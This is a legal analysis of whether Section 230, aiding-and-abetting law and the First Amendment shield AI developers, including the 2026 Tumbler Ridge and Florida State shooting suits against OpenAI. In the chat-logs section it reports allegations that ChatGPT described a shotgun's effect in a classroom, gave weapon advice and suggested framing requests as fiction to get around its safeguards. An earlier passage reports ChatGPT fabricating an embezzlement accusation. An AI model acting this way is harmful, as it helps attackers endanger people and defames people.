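Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the service must prove that it applies, as Chief Judge Seeborg explains in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). To establish aiding and abetting, the plaintiff must separately prove knowing and substantial assistance, so a defendant can win on either ground. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law and would not stop federal prosecutors from charging a developer.

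### From Force to Gonzalez

In *Force v. Facebook*, Section 230 immunity ended an ATA claim before the court considered whether Facebook had assisted Hamas. American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, and their relatives, alleged that Facebook had let Hamas, a designated organization, use its platform, and that its algorithms had introduced users to Hamas content and to each other. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook in July 2019, holding that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them and that JASTA had not implicitly repealed Section 230. Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook conveys its own message when it suggests friends and groups. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

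The Supreme Court had another chance to decide the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. ISIS gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, in Paris in November 2015, and her family sued over YouTube's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of their claims. In *Taamneh*, the trial judge had dismissed the case for lack of culpable assistance without reaching immunity. After rejecting the *Taamneh* claims, the Supreme Court concluded in a short unsigned opinion that the *Gonzalez* complaint, which made similar allegations, appeared "to state little, if any, plausible claim for relief". It set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and left the scope of Section 230 undecided.

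At the oral argument in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch said that generative AI writes poetry and polemics, which he thought went beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and he assumed for the sake of his question that Section 230 would not protect it. The remark shows how one justice might read the statutory definition, but it has no legal force.

### Who creates a model's output?

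The case against Section 230 immunity is that a model composes sentences nobody else wrote. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the company behind a chatbot does not qualify, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The law professor Ryan Calo told the legal newspaper Daily Journal that the provision does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Courts have extended immunity to cases about terrorist recruitment and false dating profiles, but the Daily Journal article *Defamation by chatbot* points out that third parties had written the material in those cases.

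In *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023) cautiously argue the opposite, writing that AI companies can perhaps rely on Section 230 to the extent that outputs derive entirely from what third parties supplied. They cite an earlier article in which Miers argued more boldly that ChatGPT only transforms a user's request into an answer made up of information from the web. On this view, the developer provides a tool that connects the user's question with material supplied by other people.

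Their article's main example is awkward for that argument. A journalist, Fred Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the link and initially responded that it couldn't. When he asked again, it produced a false summary in which a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The accusation was in neither the prompt nor the complaint, so it is hard to name another person who provided it. Walters sued OpenAI, which won in a Georgia court in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

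The answer may therefore vary with the output. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that, under recent case law, Section 230 does not cover new material but may still cover text that a model repeats word for word from its sources or its user. On that reading, a developer would have a better claim to immunity if its chatbot retrieved a terrorist group's published instructions than if the chatbot adapted them to the user's target and equipment.

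Fewer developers have raised a Section 230 defence than one might expect. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not invoked it in a suit over a user's death, and suggested that such companies doubt it would work. But OpenAI has invoked it in a similar case. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

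### Material contribution

To distinguish a service that helps create unlawful content from one that merely carries it, the Ninth Circuit considers whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. This test comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for people looking for someone to share a home. The site required users to disclose protected characteristics, such as their sex, through drop-down menus before they could use it. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content and so had no immunity for it. The site kept its immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box, where users wrote whatever they liked. Miers compares ChatGPT to that box, but the box, unlike ChatGPT, did not generate text in response to users.

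Losing immunity did not make Roommates.com liable. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company, holding that the housing discrimination law did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

Meta's ad-targeting tools in *Suddeth* are an example of tools that do not contribute materially. Scammers had used the names and photographs of real financial professionals in advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The professionals sued Meta, arguing that its algorithms had developed the ads by showing them to the people most likely to respond. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because the scammers had written and uploaded the ads and Meta's targeting tools were "content neutral on their own". He dismissed the complaint on 24 March 2026 but gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend it.

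### Bouck v. Meta

On the same day, Seeborg denied Meta immunity in *Bouck*, the penny-stock case brought by defrauded investors. Their complaint described three advertising tools, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. Flexible Format selects the images, layout and placement that Meta's software predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures, videos and text into new combinations for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write text and produce or alter images.

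Advantage+ Creative was the Meta tool that mattered most. Seeborg described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked it for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". It produced ads with that phrase and added other sales talk, including an offer of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the unlawful content. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without a scammer's prompt, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Because the lies made the ads unlawful, a tool that wrote some of those lies could have contributed materially to the illegality. He was assuming that the allegations were true, and no court has found that Meta's software wrote the ads that deceived these investors.

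Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that Seeborg did not need to call the language Meta's creation, because he could have denied immunity on the ground that Meta had plausibly contributed to the ads. In their view, contributing suggests aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge or intent, whereas creating suggests direct liability. Some direct claims, such as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, require no proof of intent. They also argue that a generative tool, like a neutral targeting tool, works the same way whatever the user's purpose.

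The distinction between contributing and creating doesn't affect immunity, because Section 230 doesn't protect anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the content. A ruling on immunity also doesn't decide who made a statement under another statute, but the lawyers are right that plaintiffs will try to use the word "creation" to argue that it does. Their point about neutrality is weaker, because although both kinds of tool may work the same way whatever the user's purpose, only the generative one adds words to the ad.

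The investors' argument saved their claim for aiding and abetting fraud in March but defeated it in June. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act bars large class actions under state law over misstatements connected with the purchase or sale of certain securities. In *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), Seeborg, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote that the investors were "trying to have it both ways". He reasoned that if Meta's false statements had drawn them into the scheme, the statements were connected with the share purchases and the Act applied, and that if the statements had made no difference, the claims failed anyway.

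The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors may refile under federal securities law. They could not sue Meta for aiding and abetting under that law, because the Supreme Court's 1994 ruling against presuming such liability was about securities fraud. They would have to show that Meta itself committed the fraud. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (7 August 2026) reports that investors in two related suits that failed for the same reason have appealed. The courts may decide those appeals entirely on securities law, without addressing who creates AI output.

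### Other rulings on AI and immunity

A company does not lose immunity merely by using AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a judge of the same court held in 2024 that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. The AI in *Ryan* was sorting other people's content, which is much closer to what Section 230 was written for.

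Chatbot cases have so far produced little law on this question. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot had allegedly made. She acknowledged that the case raised new questions about AI but relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage, according to Claims Journal (2026). A lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers may be a more direct test. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported in March that they had sued in a California federal court, alleging that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images.

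Appeals courts may take years to settle the matter. Meta tried to appeal immediately against rulings that denied it immunity in a group of cases over harmful social media design. The Ninth Circuit dismissed those appeals for lack of jurisdiction on 10 August 2026 (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, opinion by Nguyen, 2026). Companies must now wait until the trial court has finished with a case before appealing such rulings (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). A developer that loses the immunity argument in California may therefore have to hand over its internal records before any higher court considers it.

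### Does one defence undermine the other?

A developer seems to face a dilemma. Calling its model a neutral tool helps it under *Taamneh*, because a neutral tool works the same way for a criminal as for any other customer. But the plaintiff can reply that the model wrote the harmful text, which weakens the developer's claim to immunity under Section 230.

The dilemma is less serious than it seems, because Section 230 immunity depends on who created the words, while aiding-and-abetting liability depends on what the company knew and did. A developer can admit that its model composed an answer and still deny that anyone at the company knew what the user was planning. It can also argue in the alternative, since the federal rules allow inconsistent defences.

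A social network generally keeps its Section 230 immunity even if its staff read a terrorist's post and leave it up, because knowing about a post does not make the company its author. A developer probably has no such immunity when its model plans a crime for a user, but if nobody at the company has noticed that user, the developer has not knowingly helped anyone.

Proof that the model wrote detailed instructions weakens the developer's immunity defense and strengthens the claim that its help was substantial. Seeborg suggested that Meta might have learned of the fraud from a scammer's prompt. Under that reasoning, a single exchange with a model could both defeat immunity and prove knowledge.

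### The First Amendment and instructions for crime

A developer without Section 230 immunity can still argue that the First Amendment protects what its model produces. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may not punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Instructions that someone reads weeks before a crime would rarely meet that standard.

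The First Amendment may not protect instructions for committing a crime, as *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* shows. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing. James Perry, a hired killer, followed its advice when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. The judges reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions that a publisher gives with the intention of helping murderers. Paladin settled in 1999 before a trial and agreed to stop selling the book.

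To get an early decision on the constitutional question, Paladin agreed that the court could assume it meant to help criminals and knew they would use the manual to kill. The ruling rested on that unusual concession, and the judges acknowledged that the First Amendment might prevent liability if a publisher had merely foreseen that someone could misuse its book. No developer of a general-purpose model is likely to concede as much, and without that concession *Rice* gives a plaintiff much less help.

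The Supreme Court has since put similar weight on intent, holding in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) that the First Amendment does not protect speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act. In *Atchley*, Judge Pillard read the ATA to require knowledge, but not a desire for the attacks to happen. Where the only assistance is speech, the First Amendment may require more than knowledge.

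A plaintiff could answer that a chatbot's reply is more like a private conversation than a book. Courts have long treated words that help carry out a specific crime, such as one conspirator's advice to another, as part of the crime. A model's answer to a user who has described a planned attack resembles that advice in content. But unlike a conspirator, a developer whose staff never saw the exchange does not share the purpose of the crime.

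### Garcia and the question of whose speech it is

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, which had close ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following long exchanges with characters on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court also found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because of the foreseeable risks of humanlike chatbots.

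Conway also let the plaintiff proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's own alleged wrongs. This theory differs from the one in *Taamneh* because the alleged wrongdoer was the chatbot's developer, not its user. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

If a later court treats output as the developer's own speech, the First Amendment defence will conflict with Section 230 in a way that the *Taamneh* defence does not. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge", illustrates the conflict. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. The court in *Force* had treated recommendations as part of publishing other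 people's posts, so the appeals courts disagree even about platforms that don't write the content themselves.

A developer could try to avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, which Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert. But a user has no right to receive help with a murder, so the developer would have to argue that the threat of liability would make it withhold lawful answers from other users.

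## How is the theory being used against OpenAI?

In 2026, victims of two mass shootings and their families sued OpenAI over help that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had allegedly given the attackers. Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse the company of aiding and abetting under California law. Prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for the other shooting, at Florida State University.

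### The Tumbler Ridge complaints

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then shot dead five students and a teacher at a Tumbler Ridge school before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, concluded that they posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

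In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint in one of these cases, *M.G. v. Altman*, includes a count headed "Aiding and Abetting a Mass Shooting". The plaintiffs rely on the flagging and review of the first account to show knowledge. They allege that OpenAI assisted through its design choices and the instructions it gives its models, and that its intent was to pursue engagement, the time and attention users give the product. They plead the chatbot's help to Van Rootselaar "on information and belief", which means they believe it occurred but cannot yet prove it at first hand.

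Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court on 2 September. Their claims are similar, but they also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision not to call the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. British Columbia sued later that month, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

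### What California requires

California's standard jury instruction on civil aiding and abetting has three main elements:

1. The defendant knew that another person was committing, or was going to commit, a wrong against the plaintiff.
2. The defendant gave that person substantial assistance or encouragement.
3. The defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

This is close to *Taamneh*, but California courts have their own precedents on what counts as knowledge. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a bankruptcy trustee sued banks whose customers were looting a company. The appeals court held that ordinary banking can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows it is helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The trustee lost because he had alleged only that the banks knew their customers were doing something illegal.

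Under *Casey*, a routine service can be enough for liability when the provider knows what it is for, so OpenAI cannot defeat the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' claim merely by showing that it offered Van Rootselaar the same service as everyone else. But the plaintiffs must still show that OpenAI knew about a specific wrong. Investigators who considered her a credible threat in June 2025 may have believed that she was likely to shoot people, but they did not necessarily know that she would attack this school, or anyone at all, the following February. A court could treat the attack as the violence the investigators feared, but it would have to define the "specific" wrong fairly broadly.

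California courts have also said that an aider must consciously decide to take part for the purpose of assisting the wrong. The allegation about engagement seems meant to satisfy this requirement, but it is the weakest part of the count. A company can want its users to keep chatting without wanting any of them to commit murder. Twitter allegedly earned advertising revenue from ISIS posts, but the Supreme Court did not infer from this that it meant to help ISIS.

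### Did OpenAI know whom it was helping?

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is connecting what OpenAI knew with the help it gave. They allege that OpenAI knew about one user, but much of the alleged assistance comes from a design that OpenAI built for all its users. For instance, a decision to make ChatGPT more agreeable may have made it more useful to Van Rootselaar, but the people who made such a decision were not thinking of her. If staff later learn about a dangerous user, that does not make the earlier design work knowing help.

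The plaintiffs could argue instead that the assistance was the service itself, which OpenAI supplied to Van Rootselaar each time she used it. But no one at OpenAI is alleged to have known about her before the June 2025 review, and once the company closed her first account, it had stopped helping her as far as it knew. The argument would therefore cover only the time between the review and the closure, unless the plaintiffs can use the second account.

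The second account makes the claim more serious, because ChatGPT went on answering someone whom OpenAI's staff had allegedly identified as a threat. If OpenAI knew of her plans, it still knew of them after she registered again. But aiding and abetting also requires knowing that one is helping that person. A gunsmith who turns away a customer he believes to be a killer, and later unwittingly repairs a gun for the same man in disguise, has not knowingly helped him. By OpenAI's version of events, it likewise did not know that the second account was hers.

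Evidence could change this. If an employee saw the second account before the attack and recognized its owner, the plaintiffs could show that OpenAI had knowledge and continued to help at the same time. If software linked the two accounts but nobody read the alert, their case would be weaker, for the reasons that apply to any automated flag. If OpenAI had no good way to detect banned users who returned, that looks like carelessness. Since the shooting, the company has promised better detection of repeat offenders, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

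### Is silence assistance?

The accusation that has drawn the most attention is that OpenAI did not call the police, but a failure to act is usually no basis for aiding-and-abetting liability without a separate duty to act. Under California's jury instruction, knowing that someone is going to commit a wrong and failing to prevent it is not enough. The allegations about Lehane, if true, show that senior people knew more and had worse reasons for staying silent, but they do not solve this problem, because overruling a recommendation to call the police gave Van Rootselaar no new help.

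OpenAI's silence matters more to the plaintiffs' negligence claims, where the dispute is about whether it had a legal duty to act. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiffs would need a court to recognize a similar duty for a company whose chatbot a user confides in. OpenAI has said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The plaintiffs can use this policy to argue that reporting was feasible, but a company does not normally create a legal duty to the public by adopting a policy. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police, but an apology is not an admission that the law required OpenAI to do so.

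A duty could also revive the aiding count. California courts accept the *Restatement*'s alternative form of aiding liability, which may not require knowledge of the planned attack. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the company assisted the attack, so the content of the conversations matters.

### The chat logs

In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published an account of those conversations without describing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom. ChatGPT also allegedly suggested that Van Rootselaar present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. Other reports describe questions about making gun parts and fixing a faulty spring, according to Faisal (2026) in *Judge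 Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*.

If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs will have a much better argument that the assistance was substantial, though they would still have to show that it contributed to the attack. The alleged advice about fiction would also make it harder for OpenAI to blame Van Rootselaar for circumventing the safeguards, since its own product would have explained how to do it.

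The complaints alleged the chatbot's help on information and belief, but this weakness was temporary. Federal courts in California accept such allegations if the defendant holds the evidence, as OpenAI held the transcripts, and the other facts make them plausible. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to keep the conversations secret. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, required the court to seal them. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, Faisal reports. She allowed narrow redactions, including of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. The plaintiffs were due to file amended complaints on 8 December that quoted the conversations at length.

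The amended complaints can quote what ChatGPT wrote instead of alleging it on information and belief. Transcripts are less likely to show who at OpenAI read them, what that person concluded or who decided against calling the police. Some of the claims about Lehane also rest on information and belief, and the plaintiffs will need internal messages or testimony to prove them. Corley did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

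### The motion to move the cases to Canada

OpenAI has moved to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits on the ground that they belong in Canada. Its motions rely on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American court decline a case if a foreign court is available and clearly more suitable. The company argues that the witnesses to the shooting, along with the police, mental-health providers and school officials, are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It had filed dozens of these motions by 18 September. It also argues that the case raises "significant issues of British Columbia law and public policy", as quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

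The plaintiffs have a good argument for keeping the part of the case about OpenAI's own conduct in California. The company is based there, and the people who designed ChatGPT and handled the flagged account are presumably easier to question there. British Columbia's own decision to sue in California also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the province's interests require a Canadian court. But a jury would have to weigh the company's conduct against that of Canadian institutions, and much of the evidence about those institutions is in Canada.

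A judge can grant such a motion without deciding whether the aiding count is legally sound. If Corley grants it, the plaintiffs would have to start again in British Columbia, perhaps under that province's law, and a court might never apply California's aiding standard to the facts. If she denies it, OpenAI can still challenge the count on its merits. The motions appeared to be undecided on 7 December 2026, and OpenAI may have to refile them because the complaints were amended.

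### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and seriously injured five others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner planned the attack over months of conversations with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, including how to load the shotgun he tried to fire first.

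According to Joshi, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner then used a handgun. The shotgun advice therefore did little to cause Chabba's death, though it may shock a jury. The alleged handgun advice is more relevant to causation, but OpenAI could reply that similar information is easy to find.

Joshi describes ChatGPT as "co-conspiring" with Ikner, but she mainly accuses OpenAI of negligence and of making a defective product. She faults it for not warning the public and not building a product that would alert a person to a planned attack. The Tumbler Ridge families, by contrast, allege that employees reviewed the conversations, while Joshi complains that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognize the threat. ChatGPT's failure to alert anyone may be evidence of negligence, but it does not show that OpenAI had the knowledge that an aiding claim requires.

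Joshi also tries to answer a Section 230 defence in advance. She argues that ChatGPT communicates directly with its users, unlike a passive store of other people's information, and that OpenAI is responsible for the information used to train it. The training argument is weaker because other people wrote much of what models learn from. She would do better to emphasize that ChatGPT generated the answers Ikner received.

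In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a widow's suit over the FSU shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October, while the motion was still undecided, that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). By 27 August, a survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

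### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

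The comparison leaves out the main legal obstacle. ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to charge OpenAI or someone who works there. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and some act or word meant to help bring it about. This is more demanding than the civil rule, under which a plaintiff may win by proving knowledge and substantial help. Prosecutors must also prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

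Prosecutors would therefore need evidence that somebody at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen, and nothing in Uthmeier's announcement suggests that anyone did. The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies on threats and on cooperation with the police, its organizational charts, and the names of employees working on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for handling dangerous users, but they are much more likely to reveal poor procedures than a wish to help a gunman.

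Prosecutors could try charging manslaughter, which does not require such intent. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", meaning reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI itself failed very seriously and that this failure caused the deaths, as in the recklessness prosecutions discussed in Just Security's guide. OpenAI could also invoke Section 230 if a court thought it covered ChatGPT's answers, since its exception for criminal law applies only to federal crimes.

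The investigation was still open on 2 September 2026, when Bond described it as separate from a civil suit that Florida had brought in June. In that suit, the state accuses OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, including for children. To win on those claims, Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to help a killer. On 28 September, the attorney general sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026).

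### No suit under the Anti-Terrorism Act

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued an AI developer under the ATA over a user's attack. Neither shooting would fit the Act on the facts alleged. The Florida attack took place inside the United States, and Joshi's claims rest on state law. The Tumbler Ridge attack happened abroad, but no one alleges that a designated organization planned or authorized it, and the Act would not help victims who are not Americans. Any ruling on the merits of the Tumbler Ridge count will therefore be about California law, and courts hearing ATA cases would not have to follow it.
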